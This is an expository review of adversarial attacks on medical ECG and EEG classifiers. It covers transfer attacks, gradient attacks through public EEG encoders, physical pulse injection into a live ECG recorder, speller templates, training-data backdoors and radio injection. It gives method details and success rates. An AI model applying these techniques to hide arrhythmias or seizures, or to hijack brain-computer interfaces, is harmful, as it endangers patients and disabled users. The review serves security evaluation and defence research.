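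The "other patients" in this table still came from the same dataset. The reproduced arrhythmia network and its original were trained on recordings from different devices as well as different patients, a wider gap than any in the table. Private training data from a hospital's own machines could make transfer harder than it was in these tests.

Attacks can transfer better between models that share a starting point. Developers often take a network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and train it further on medical images. On the retina images, this pre-training raised the AUC without an attack from 0.86 to 0.94. When the target and the surrogate were both pre-trained and had the same design, the attack reduced the AUC to 0.00, meaning that practically every diseased image scored below the healthy ones. When both were pre-trained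 but had different designs, the AUC fell to 0.24. For networks that started from random parameters, the AUC under attack was 0.44 with the same design and 0.55 with different designs.

When only the target was pre-trained on ImageNet, its AUC under attack stayed at 0.80 or more, so pre-training the target was not enough to make it easy to fool. The surrogate also needed to start from the same pre-trained weights, which an attacker can easily get when they are public. Sharing pre-training helped attacks less on X-rays. On lymph node images, where pre-training did not improve accuracy, it mostly made attacks less effective. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit more from pre-training also keep more of what they learned in it, so their decision boundaries lie closer together. The same reasoning could apply to EEG classifiers built on a shared public encoder.

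Whether the target was pre-trained mattered even more when its training set was small. Bortsova and colleagues trained targets on a tenth of the available patients and attacked them with surrogates trained on separate, larger sets. Targets with random starting parameters lost at most 0.03 in AUC. For retina images, this was partly because the small network performed poorly even without an attack, with an AUC of only 0.61. But the small network for lymph nodes also fell only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78. The pre-trained retina network fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

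As a precaution, Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep the model's design and the details of its training data secret and rely less on standard components. Their results support this, but they propose it only as an addition to other defences. Secrecy also makes independent testing harder and does not protect against someone who obtains the model. The researchers advise against hiding how developers evaluate a system.

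Zhang and Wu's experiment on signals tests some of the same questions as Bortsova and colleagues' work, and both found that attacks usually do the most damage when the surrogate has the same design as the target. Zhang and Wu's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because their black-box substitute was trained on data from different people but also on the target's labels, which Bortsova and colleagues didn't use for their surrogates. A cleaner ECG test would train several networks of one design on different groups of patients, then on recordings from different devices, and use each as a surrogate for the others.

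### Commercial image services

In all of these experiments, the researchers had trained both the surrogate and the target. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial services without knowing their designs or training data: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. These were also image classifiers, and the companies may have changed them since. For object recognition, they altered 200 photographs from ten classes under each of 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, then sent the resulting 36,000 images to the services.

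Deciding what counted as a success was difficult because a service may return several labels with different scores, and its labels don't match those of the surrogate. For example, a service might label a photograph of a baseball "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues made lists of acceptable labels by hand and ignored labels with low scores.

| Share of altered images sent | Google | Baidu | Amazon | Alibaba |
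|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label missing | 23.2% | 19.3% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Surrogate's wrong label present | 10.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 9.7% |

These averages cover settings that used surrogates from ResNet, a common family of image networks. They include weak attacks as well as strong ones, so they reflect the results of an attacker who picks a method at random. With FGSM, the correct label was missing about 7 percentage points more often than with Mao and colleagues' baseline attack. The rates are also shares of all images sent, so they may include some that a service would have got wrong anyway. They can't be compared with Bortsova and colleagues' figures to measure how much transfer drops outside the laboratory, because the tasks, perturbations and scoring all differ. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks perform poorly on average but still succeed often enough to take seriously,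 given how few resources they take.

Stronger white-box attacks often transferred less well. Single-step FGSM transferred better than multi-step PGD, and methods that search for the smallest possible change were among the worst. This may be because taking more steps on the surrogate exploits more of its peculiarities. A high white-box success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack transfers.

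Another result from Mao and colleagues makes their evidence for transfer harder to interpret. They added random patterns of +0.1 and −0.1 to an image, without using gradients, until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images made the correct label disappear in 39.1% of cases at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Alibaba and 16.5% at Amazon, well above the averages in the table. The services may share weaknesses with the surrogate, or heavy noise may simply disrupt them. Testing random patterns of the same size that weren't selected for fooling the surrogate would help to tell which. Zhang and Wu ran that kind of control and found that noise had almost no effect on their EEG networks, so their evidence for transfer is stronger, although they didn't attack a product.

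For targeted transfer, the second row of Mao and colleagues' table overstates how well an attacker can choose which wrong label a model gives, because they treated whatever wrong label the surrogate gave as the target. The correct label could also still be in the list. Even by this measure, attacks designed to produce a particular label did worse than the others.

A task with two classes has only one wrong label, so an untargeted attack is also a targeted one. Zhang and Wu's results on the P300 and error tasks therefore count as targeted transfer too, but their motor imagery results don't. The same would be true of an ECG classifier that only separates AF from everything else. With the four classes of the PhysioNet data, a transferred perturbation could change the label from AF to "noise" and count as an untargeted success, though the user might then be asked to record again. To hide the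 AF, the perturbation would have to make the target model output "normal".

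## Attacking private EEG models through a public encoder

An attacker who can't see a private model usually has to guess its design and train a surrogate on similar data. There is much less to guess if the developer built the model on a network that anyone can download. In Bortsova and colleagues' retina tests, attacks did by far the most damage when the surrogate and the target started from the same public weights. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, August 2026) tests a similar weakness for EEG. Its attacker has the public network and a few labelled recordings but sends no queries to the private model, whereas the boundary attack on an ECG network needed more than 30,000 queries for each recording.

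### A public encoder inside a private model

An encoder turns a stretch of signal into a list of numbers, called features, which a simpler classifier can sort into classes. Developers train EEG encoders on large collections of recordings, mostly without labels. To train the encoder CBraMod, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) cut each 30-second, 19-channel recording into 570 one-second pieces, hid some of them and had the network reconstruct them. They used more than 9,000 hours of EEG from Temple University Hospital and published their code.

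A developer can adapt such an encoder to a task in two ways. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer on its features. Full fine-tuning continues training the encoder as well.

Cong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which encoder the private model came from and can compute gradients through the public version. The attacker also has a small reference set of labelled EEG for the same task and classes. The attacker cannot see the private model's parameters or outputs, but can edit the digital signal before the model classifies it. The attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label.

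### From labelled examples to a gradient

FGSM works by raising a loss, but an encoder outputs features rather than labels, so it provides no classification loss directly. A task-agnostic attack can instead push the features away from their original values, but this wastes much of the perturbation if they move in a direction that doesn't affect the private classifier's output. Cong and colleagues use the reference set to estimate which directions affect that output.

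Let $f$ be the public encoder and $\phi$ a rescaling of its features. The attacker has $K$ reference examples $x_i$ for each class $c$ and averages their rescaled features into a class prototype:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(f(x_i))$$

A new signal $x$ gets a score for each class, which is the cosine of the angle between its own rescaled features and that class's prototype. The proxy loss turns these scores into probabilities and is large when the true class $y$ gets a low one:

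$$s_c(x)=\cos\big(\phi(f(x)),\,p_c\big), \qquad L_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}$$

Suppose a seizure recording scores 0.4 for "seizure" and −0.4 for "no seizure". The scores always have opposite signs when there are two classes of equal size, because the rescaling makes the prototypes point in opposite directions. The probability of the true class is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If a perturbation changes the scores to −0.2 and 0.2, the probability falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.91.

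The rescaling is needed because EEG features vary a lot between people and sessions, even within a class, and much more in some directions than in others. A direction that varies widely for reasons unrelated to the task could dominate the cosine. Whitening corrects this by dividing each direction by its standard deviation within the classes. But 20 examples per class give poor estimates, and a direction whose variance happens to look tiny would get far too much weight. Shrinkage pulls each estimated variance $\lambda_j$ towards the average $\bar\lambda$:

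$$\tilde\lambda_j=(1-\rho)\lambda_j+\rho\bar\lambda, \qquad \phi(h)_j=\frac{v_j^{\top}(h-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\tilde\lambda_j+\eta}}$$

Here $h$ is a list of features, $\bar h$ is its average over the reference set, $v_j$ is one of the directions in which the examples vary, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, ordinary whitening boosts the second by a factor of three relative to the first. With $\rho=0.4$, the value in the main experiments, the variances become 7.4 and 2.6, and the factor drops to 1.7.

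The attack then takes a single FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ through the public encoder, with $L_{\text{proxy}}$ as the loss. The private model does not appear anywhere in this calculation. If its developer used linear probing, though, the attacker already has nearly all of it. Let the private linear layer give class $c$ the score $g_c(x)=w_c^{\top}f(x)+b_c$. The gradient that would favour a wrong class $k$ over the true class $y$ is

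$$\nabla_x(g_k-g_y)=J_f(x)^{\top}(w_k-w_y)$$

where $J_f(x)$, the Jacobian, lists how fast each feature changes with each sample of the signal. The attacker can compute it exactly, and only has to estimate the difference between the weights $w_k$ and $w_y$, which is what the prototypes are for. Full fine-tuning changes $f$ as well, so the attacker's Jacobian is then only an approximation.

### Results on 40 private models

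Cong and colleagues built their own "private" models for three public datasets: four-class motor imagery, three-class emotion recognition and two-class seizure detection. They used three general-purpose encoders (LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod) on all three tasks, and a specialised one, MIRepNet, on motor imagery. They adapted each encoder in both ways for each task, and tested both on new people and on people whose data the model had been trained on, for a total of 40 configurations. The main experiments used 20 reference examples per class and $\varepsilon=0.1$ on signals standardised to a standard deviation of 1, which is a change of 2 microvolts on a channel with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts.

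Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.90 percentage points across the 36 configurations with general-purpose encoders, compared with 5.93 points under a task-agnostic attack. The average drop was 31.78 points for linearly probed models and 14.02 points for fully fine-tuned ones. The table breaks these averages down by task.

| Task | Guessing | Linear probing, before and after attack | Full fine-tuning, before and after attack |
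|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 25% | 48.5% → 11.2% | 52.9% → 33.7% |
| Emotion | 33% | 59.1% → 29.1% | 68.0% → 53.7% |
| Seizure detection | 50% | 64.3% → 36.2% | 69.6% → 61.0% |

Under the attack, the fine-tuned models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Gaussian noise lowered balanced accuracy by about 1.6 points on average, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Most of the drop from noise came from LaBraM's emotion models. One fully fine-tuned emotion model, tested on people who were also in its training data, fell from 86.04% to 71.23% under noise and to 44.93% under the attack. The task-agnostic attack lowered its accuracy almost as far, to 46.49%, so this model seems to have been fragile in general.

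The method depends only moderately on its settings. With one reference example per class, too few for whitening, an unwhitened version still lowered motor imagery accuracy on new people by 2.41 to 19.25 points. The average drop across the six general-purpose models in this test was 20.06 points with 20 examples and 30.31 with 100. Redrawing the 20 examples ten times gave an average drop of 18.69 points, so the main result did not depend on one favorable draw. Taking several steps instead of one made the attack a little stronger overall, whereas Mao and colleagues found that single-step attacks transferred better to commercial image services. Extra steps may have helped here because the surrogate shares the target's encoder.

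### Weak seizure detectors and small effects

Seizure detection is the most clinical of the three tasks, but its results are the least alarming because several of the detectors hardly worked before the attack. The CBraMod model with linear probing had a balanced accuracy of 54.00% on new people, when guessing would give 50%. The attack lowered it to 33.78%, a drop of about 20 points, but nobody could have relied on the detector anyway. The result still shows that the perturbation controls the network's output, because a harmless perturbation wouldn't push accuracy so far below chance.

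Better models could be built from the same encoders. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 75.21% for CBraMod with linear probing on the same dataset, again on new people, in *EEG-FM-Compass*, a benchmark from the same laboratory. They selected the seizure-free stretches differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Commercial detectors have to meet a different standard. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reposts, the seizure detector made by Ceribell, a portable EEG company, agreed with a panel of neurologists on 94% to 97% of positive cases. That figure isn't balanced accuracy, but a detector with this record is a very different target from one with a balanced accuracy of 54%.

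Only two of the twelve seizure models in the 36 configurations had a balanced accuracy above 80% before the attack. Both were fully fine-tuned and tested on familiar people. The attack reduced the accuracy of the one built on Neuro-GPT from 85.51% to 63.40%, but that of the one built on CBraMod only from 81.80% to 77.37%. Good accuracy therefore did not guarantee resistance. Doubling the perturbation limit to 0.2 reduced the CBraMod model's accuracy to 72.94%. Across the six fully fine-tuned seizure models, the standard attack made about one in eight correct predictions wrong.

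Balanced accuracy also combines missed seizures and false alarms. Cong and colleagues do not report the two separately, so their results can't show how often the attack would hide a seizure. No EEG specialist read the altered traces. Three example traces have a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, but this follows from the settings, because changing every sample by 0.1 in a signal with a standard deviation of 1 adds noise with a hundredth of the signal's energy.

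### What the attacker was given

The private model was hidden, but the attacker still had advantages, including the true label of each recording, which is the $y$ in the loss. Someone who edits a stored seizure recording may well know that it contains a seizure. But an attacker can't tell from a raw trace which movement a person was imagining, and in a two-class task a wrong guess would make the attack push the signal towards the correct answer. Zhang and Wu had earlier avoided the need for true labels by using the labels that the attacker's own model predicted. Cong and colleagues report no results with predicted labels, which would probably make the attack weaker. Access to the true labels also helps explain how accuracy on four-class motor imagery could fall as low as 1.39%.

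The reference examples were also unusually well matched. In the main experiments, they came from the same pool of recordings as the private model's training data, without overlapping it. In tests on familiar people, they came from the victims themselves. An outsider would more likely have EEG from other people and another device. To test this case, Cong and colleagues took 74 examples per class from one person in a different motor imagery dataset and attacked six models on new people. Balanced accuracy fell by 16.70 points on average, with a range of 6.64 to 32.41. The attack still worked, though 74 outside examples per class did somewhat less damage than 20 from the private model's pool. This is the paper's best evidence that a real outsider could use the method, but it covers only motor imagery.

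The attacker also edited the signal after filtering and standardisation, at the input to the network. This may matter a lot for MIRepNet, which showed the largest drops (44.06 to 59.92 points), because its software interpolates 45 channels from 22 electrodes before the signal reaches the network. If the attack changed the 45 channels independently, as the limit on the standardised input implies, in general no edit to the 22-channel recording could produce the same input. Someone editing the stored file would have to compute the gradient back through the interpolation and accept a more restricted perturbation.

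Finally, the same people developed the models and attacked them, using the same preprocessing for both. A private company might use different preprocessing. The shrinkage setting of 0.4 also gave the strongest average attack in a comparison on the motor imagery models. If Cong and colleagues chose it for that reason, they used feedback that an attacker without queries would not have. The effect would be small, since removing all differences between the variances still gave an average drop of 17.80 points, compared with 20.06 at the chosen setting.

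### Why a shared encoder is a plausible route

Even without these advantages, an attacker who knows the encoder is much better off than one who has to guess a whole model. A private network could have almost any design, but there are few public encoders. Liu and colleagues list 55 EEG encoders and could find code and trained weights for only 12. The attack requires that others reuse such weights, and all six encoders in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how EEG models cope with ordinary disturbances, started from public weights. An attacker could also prepare one method and use it against every product built on the same encoder.

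However, an attacker who can't query the product can't easily check which encoder it uses. Cong and colleagues always computed the attack on the same encoder that the target model used. They did not try, for example, a perturbation computed on LaBraM against a model built on CBraMod, so it is unknown how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack. That test would also show how much of the damage comes from the shared weights and how much from patterns that any network trained on EEG might learn.

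Developers who want the best accuracy have reason to avoid the most vulnerable arrangement. Linear probing is a standard way to evaluate encoders, as *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) notes, but it often makes a poor final model. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, nine of the 12 encoders did significantly better with full fine-tuning. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) found that only five encoders beat an ordinary network trained for each task when used with linear probing, while most encoders beat it after full fine-tuning. A developer might not need a public encoder. For seizure detection on new people, the best model in Liu and colleagues' comparison was a small network trained from scratch, with a balanced accuracy of 80.18%.

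A company could also train its own copy of a public design. Liu and colleagues report that training CBraMod takes 120 hours on four graphics cards, which most manufacturers could manage. The attacker would then know the design but not the weights. Attacks on the retina networks were much weaker under that condition, but not harmless.

Research on images suggests that other kinds of models share this problem and that attackers may need less knowledge than Cong, Liu and Wu assumed. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) used a public image encoder to compute a single perturbation for many images, without knowing the data behind either the encoder or the models built on it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) extends this approach to force a class the attacker chooses, which would be more useful against a diagnostic system than an arbitrary error. Public training data are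 another shared weakness. Bagley and colleagues describe an attack in which someone plants altered EEG recordings in a dataset before its release. The flaw appears only after a user adapts a model from those recordings to a new person, and the attacker needs no access to that person's data.

### Do clinical products use public encoders?

No clinical EEG product is publicly known to be built on one of these encoders. NeuroPace's FDA-approved ECoG Assistant helps doctors review recordings from an implanted epilepsy device. The company developed it using 124,450 of its own recordings that epilepsy specialists had labelled. Natus sells a bedside EEG system that uses Persyst's seizure-detection algorithms. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, describes Ceribell's algorithms as proprietary.

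These descriptions are weak evidence, because a company can call a model proprietary even if it started from public weights, and has little reason to advertise where those weights came from. The dates are somewhat better evidence. About two thirds of the encoders that Liu and colleagues list appeared in 2025 or 2026, and medical products take time to develop and clear, so many products now in use probably predate them. This argument will be weaker for products that reach the market in the next few years.

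ECG developers can already build on public encoders too. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) compares three earlier ECG encoders whose weights are public, and *ExChanGeAI* (2025) offers an open encoder trained on more than a million ECGs, with software that lets people without machine-learning expertise fine-tune it. It is unclear whether any ECG product on the market uses such an encoder. Cong and colleagues tested only EEG, so the size of the effect on ECG models would have to be measured separately.

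## Injecting a prepared perturbation into a live signal

Nearly every attack described so far requires write access to the digital signal, and Chen and colleagues only simulated their attack on a live ECG. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) wired a signal generator into a home-made ECG recorder and added precomputed pulses to a volunteer's live ECG signal. In simulation, the better pulse produced the label they wanted 65.4% of the time. On the live signal, 40 of these pulses produced about five extra beats with that label.

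### What the pulse had to do

Han and Chen attacked networks that label a whole recording. Ono and colleagues attacked one that labels single heartbeats, which they consider closer to how all-day monitoring would work. Software finds each beat, cuts it out, resizes it to a fixed length and scales its height to run from 0 to 1. The network then assigns the beat to one of five classes from a US standard: N (normal), S (a premature beat from the heart's upper chambers or the node below them), V (a premature beat from the lower chambers), F (a fusion of V and N) and Q (paced or unclassifiable).

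Ono and colleagues wanted one pulse that would make the classifier label any beat S and another that would make it label any beat V. They had to prepare each pulse before the heartbeat arrived, so it had to work on beats of every class. It also had to work at any position within the beat, because hardware can't place it exactly. They kept their pulses shorter than a single beat because Chen and colleagues' perturbations lasted between 5 and 30 seconds, long enough for the patient to move or the heart rate to change.

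The pulse also had to get through a filter that keeps only 0.5 to 50 Hz, a stricter test than Chen and colleagues' filters. Finally, the pulse could not disrupt the software that finds the beats. If it looks like an R peak, the software detects a false heartbeat and cuts the signal in the wrong places. Preliminary experiments suggested that the simplest remedy was to keep the pulse low.

Most of this goes into one objective function. The search looks for the pulse $b_{adv}$ that maximises

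$$\mathbb{E}_{b,\,s}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid b + T(b_{adv};\, s)\big)\Big] - \lambda \sum_f \big|M(f)\cdot \mathcal{F}(f;\, b_{adv})\big|$$

In the first term, $b$ is a beat drawn from the training data, $s$ is a random shift, and $T$ places the pulse at that shift. The term is the average log-probability of the target label $y_t$ over all beats and positions, which is Expectation Over Transformation again. In the second term, $\mathcal{F}$ gives the strength of the pulse at frequency $f$, and $M(f)$ is 1 for frequencies that the filter removes and 0 for the rest. If a pulse has a strength of 3 at 10 Hz and 1 at 70 Hz, and the filter removes only 70 Hz, the term penalizes only the strength of 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

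A separate search sets the height. It starts with a limit equal to the full height of a beat and lowers it in steps of 0.1 for as long as the success rate stays above a threshold. When a step fails, the search returns to the previous limit and halves the step, and it stops after five failures in a row. For the S pulse the threshold was 65%, and the search ended at a height of 0.1875 with a success rate of 65.4%. The simulated rate is therefore more or less the threshold that Ono and colleagues had set, and a taller pulse would presumably have done better. They could not get a V pulse to the same threshold at a reasonable height, so they lowered the threshold and accepted 56.2% at a height of 0.4. On a beat that spans 1 millivolt, the S pulse would be about 0.19 millivolts high, roughly the size of a P wave, and the V pulse would be about 0.4 millivolts high.

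### An audio mixer between the electrode and the classifier

Ono and colleagues trained the target network themselves, using a published design and a public collection of arrhythmia recordings, and knew all its parameters. The network correctly classified 93.4% of test beats from that collection.

The live test used an ordinary electrode attached to a volunteer's chest. A small commercial chip module amplified and filtered the signal, which then went to both a laptop and an audio mixer. The laptop, with a data-acquisition device, acted as the attacker, and the mixer added the attacker's output to the heartbeat signal. An Arduino, a hobbyist microcontroller board, digitised the sum. Software then filtered it, found the beats and passed them to the network.

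The attacker's laptop recorded the heartbeat signal for five seconds, measured its height and the average gap between beats, and scaled the stored pulse to match. It then generated five seconds of output with pulses at the same rhythm. A recording period like this lets an attacker match a heartbeat they couldn't know in advance, at least while the heart keeps a steady pace.

The pulses were injected inside the recorder, after the amplifier, so they did not have to pass through the skin, the electrode or the amplifier's filter. Anyone copying the attack would have to open the device or build the circuit into it. Injecting there is much easier than injecting through the air around a patient, but the attack still had to work on a real analogue signal. According to Ono and colleagues, no earlier ECG attack had done so.

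The volunteer had no known heart disorder, so the classifier should have labelled every beat N. Ten two-minute trials had no injection, ten used the S pulse and ten used the V pulse, with 40 injections in each trial under attack.

### From 65% to 12%

The table gives the average number of beats per trial. The last column is the sum of the others.

| Injection | N | S | V | F | Q | All beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
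| None | 138.6 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150.2 |
| S pulse | 124.2 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140.6 |
| V pulse | 112.6 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 161.1 |

The S pulse added 4.8 S labels per trial, or 12% of the 40 injections, compared with 65.4% in simulation. The V pulse added 3.1 V labels, or 8%, compared with 56.2%. Both rates were less than a fifth of those in simulation.

Even the increase of 4.8 false S labels needs some care, because the network labeled an average of 11.6 normal beats per trial as S without any attack. The attack added fewer than half that many. If errors fell independently on each beat, a difference of 4.8 over ten trials would be about three standard errors, so it is probably not chance. But errors in one person's recording tend to cluster, and Ono and colleagues don't report how much the trials varied. The V result is easier to interpret in this respect, because no V labels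 appeared in the trials without injection.

The headline figure of "3-5 times out of 40 attempts" leaves out the result in the bottom row. The V pulse produced 44.9 S labels per trial, 33 more than the network gave without an attack and far more than the pulse designed to produce them. Very few beats became unclassifiable. The total number of abnormal labels rose from 11.6 to 48.5 per trial, an increase of almost 37 for 40 injections. The V pulse would therefore have worked well for an attacker who only wanted the machine to report an unhealthy heart, but neither pulse was good at producing a specific diagnosis.

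It isn't clear that this had much to do with adversarial optimisation. Ono and colleagues suspect that class S is special, and it may simply be where the network puts beats that look slightly unusual. The software also found about 11 more beats per trial with the V pulse than with no pulse. The volunteer's heart may just have been beating faster, or the taller pulse may have triggered false detections, which the height limit was meant to prevent. The experiment had no control that injected an ordinary bump of the same height and length at the same moments. Such a control would have shown how much of the effect needed a computed shape.

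Ono and colleagues suggest several reasons for the loss, including hardware noise and changes in heart rhythm. The pulses follow the average rhythm of the previous five seconds, but the heart doesn't keep exactly to that rhythm. If it speeds up from 75 to 79 beats a minute just as the output starts, the sixth pulse arrives 0.2 seconds late, a quarter of the original 0.8-second gap between beats. The random shifts in the objective should compensate for some of this delay, but the pulse also has the wrong length if the rhythm has changed.

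A pulse that lands on an R peak causes a different problem because the software scales each beat to run from 0 to 1. A pulse of 0.4 on top of the peak therefore shrinks everything else in the beat by about 29%. The objective function adds the pulse to a beat that is already scaled and doesn't rescale the result, so the optimisation doesn't account for this shrinkage.

The audio mixer may also have contributed, though Ono and colleagues don't discuss it. Audio equipment is designed for frequencies above about 20 Hz, and much of an ECG signal is below that.

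The fall in success rate from 65% to 12% may be partly due to the change in the heartbeats tested, not just the hardware. The simulated rates come from test beats of all five classes in a public database, while the live beats were all normal and came from one person outside it. Normal beats, or this person's, may be harder to change. Ono and colleagues could have separated the two effects by adding the same pulses digitally to the recordings from the ten trials without injection. If the success rate had stayed near 65%, the hardware would explain the drop.

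Ono and colleagues write that an ECG specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious, because the pulses add prominent noise. The specialist might still read the rhythm correctly, as Chen and colleagues' cardiologists did. But Ono and colleagues report no reading by a clinician, so it remains unclear whether their altered beats are adversarial examples. They conclude that the attack realistically needs a hospital insider with access to both the device and the network's parameters.

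### Templates for EEG spellers

EEG attacks face the same difficulties, and the many electrodes add another. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) lists several reasons the perturbations of Zhang and Wu are hard to use on a live signal. They are complex to generate and differ for every channel and every stretch of EEG. The attacker also needs the complete stretch and its exact starting time before computing anything, and by then the classifier already has the signal.

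In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) prepared a fixed template so that the attack didn't need the complete signal. They attacked two kinds of speller, systems that let people who can't move or speak choose letters by looking at a screen. Both used conventional signal processing instead of deep networks, because that is what most practical spellers use.

The first kind, a P300 speller, shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns one at a time in random order. About 300 milliseconds after a row or column containing the character the user wants flashes, the EEG shows a small positive wave, the P300. The classifier decides after each flash whether that wave is present, and the computer picks the character where the most likely row and column cross. When each row and column flashes 15 times, one character takes 31.5 seconds.

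To build the template, Zhang and colleagues took all the training stretches without a P300, computed for each the direction that would make the classifier see one, and added the directions up:

$$\tilde{P} = -\sum_{X \in D} \frac{\nabla_X L(X, \text{target})}{\lVert \nabla_X L(X, \text{target}) \rVert}$$

Here $D$ is the set of stretches without a P300, and $L(X, \text{target})$ is the loss with "target" as the correct answer. The minus sign is there because lowering this loss makes the classifier more likely to answer "target". They filtered the sum to between 0.1 and 15 Hz, kept the first 350 milliseconds and scaled every channel to an $L_2$ norm of 0.5. Spread over 84 samples, that is about 0.055 standard deviations per sample, or roughly 1 microvolt on a channel with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts.

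The attacker can use one template for all 36 characters, choosing the character by when the template is added. To spell Z, the attacker adds it whenever Z's row or column flashes, or 30 times over 15 repeats. On public recordings from two people, the speller produced the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average. The attack also worked on public recordings from eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Random noise with the same energy had almost no effect.

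The attack's success rate dropped quickly when Zhang and colleagues delayed the template relative to the flash, so they suggest hiding the timing information as a defence. That would stop an attacker who taps the software, but perhaps not one who can see the flashes on the screen.

The other kind of speller makes each of 40 characters flicker at its own rate, from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz. Looking at a character produces EEG activity at that character's frequency, called a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). For each candidate frequency, the speller finds the weighted mixture of channels that correlates best with sine and cosine waves at that frequency and its multiples. It then picks the frequency with the highest correlation.

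The weights change with every new stretch of EEG, so there is no fixed model to differentiate. The squared correlation is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix $S$ that depends on the EEG $X$ and the reference waves $Y_f$. Its gradient is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues maximised the sum of all the eigenvalues instead:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{X} \mathrm{tr}\, S(X + \delta,\, Y_f)$$

That sum divided by the number of channels is never more than the largest eigenvalue, so increasing the sum raises a lower bound on the correlation. The search also penalised the template's energy and kept only frequencies from 7 to 90 Hz, the band that the speller uses.

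The test covered the eight users, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. Each user had 40 templates, one for each character, made from that user's first 40 trials and tested on the remaining 200. For six of the users, the attack changed the output to the attacker's chosen character 70% to 100% of the time. It was less successful on the other two. The perturbation's amplitude was about an eighteenth of the signal's.

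Such a template looks like a wave at the attacker's frequency when magnified, so it partly imitates the brain's response to another character. This helps explain why delays hardly mattered here, since a delayed sine wave is still a mixture of sine and cosine at the same frequency, and the speller compares the EEG with both. Plain sine waves with the same energy did less damage, so the pattern across channels must also matter.

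Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks only in software, adding the templates to stored recordings and using the classifier's details and each user's own EEG. They write that a template can be added to the signal as soon as a trial starts, and that attackers could therefore use it in practice. The attacker doesn't need to know the rest of the trial's EEG in advance, but the P300 template still has a separate waveform for each of 64 channels, and the SSVEP template has one for each of nine. An attacker without access to the digital signal would need to produce a different voltage of about a microvolt at each electrode, even though neighbouring electrodes pick up some of each other's voltage.

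*Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) addresses this last difficulty by modelling how a signal spreads over the scalp and searching for perturbations that are possible under that model. The target is EEGNet, the small network that Zhang and Wu had also attacked, here running in a real wearable interface. More than 50% of the attacks succeeded. However, the spread was only modelled, and Ono and colleagues' results suggest that an electrode on a person's head may not achieve the same rate.

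*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack that doesn't require computing a complicated perturbation. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model gives a chosen label whenever a simple pulse appears in the EEG. Someone could insert the pulse during recording, and it would work on any stretch of signal. But the attacker must first reach the training data, which is a different and possibly harder kind of access.

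### Injection into real products

Researchers have remotely injected false signals into commercial EEG equipment. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) transmitted radio waves whose strength rose and fell in the pattern of the brain wave they wanted to fake. The structure of the EEG equipment acted as an antenna and picked up the waves. To fake a 13 Hz rhythm, for example, the transmitter would raise and lower its strength 13 times a second. The attack worked on research equipment from Neuroelectrics, the open-source OpenBCI and the consumer headband Muse. The researchers used it to type any character they chose on a virtual keyboard, crash a drone and make a meditation app falsely report calm.

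*Brain-Hack* provides stronger evidence about products than anything in the speller study, but its attack uses false brain waves rather than adversarial examples. It shows that an outsider can reach the signal, but not that radio could deliver a 64-channel template with the right voltage on each channel. A single transmitter seems poorly suited to that.

Xiali Hei's group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette also injected signals into EEG recordings without touching the person, and measured how much the performance of several machine-learning models dropped. The group presents this as the first physical injection attack on such models. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues claim to be the first to remotely hack an EEG device, which is compatible with the Lafayette claim because it concerns the device rather than the models.

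For ECG, the clearest case on a commercial device is *Broken Hearted*, which attacked the Nymi Band, a wristband that recognises its wearer by their heartbeat. The attackers collected data from 41 people with several kinds of monitor, and worked out how to convert a heartbeat recorded on one device into what another would have recorded. They fed the band imitation ECGs from a waveform generator, a computer's sound card and an ordinary audio player. So a cheap audio player can put a prepared ECG into a product through its normal sensor. But the attack replaced the whole heartbeat, so it avoided the synchronisation problem that Ono and colleagues had. It also involved no patients or diagnosis.

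An attacker can also disturb the person instead of the electronics. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022), in *Adversarial Stimuli*, made small changes to what participants saw while they used an interface controlled by imagined movements. The interface's performance fell across all participants (p = 0.0003), and the effect was larger under induced stress. Because the altered brain activity is genuine, it passes through every filter in the normal way. These preliminary experiments showed that the changes made the interface less reliable, but did not show that an attacker could make it give a chosen command.

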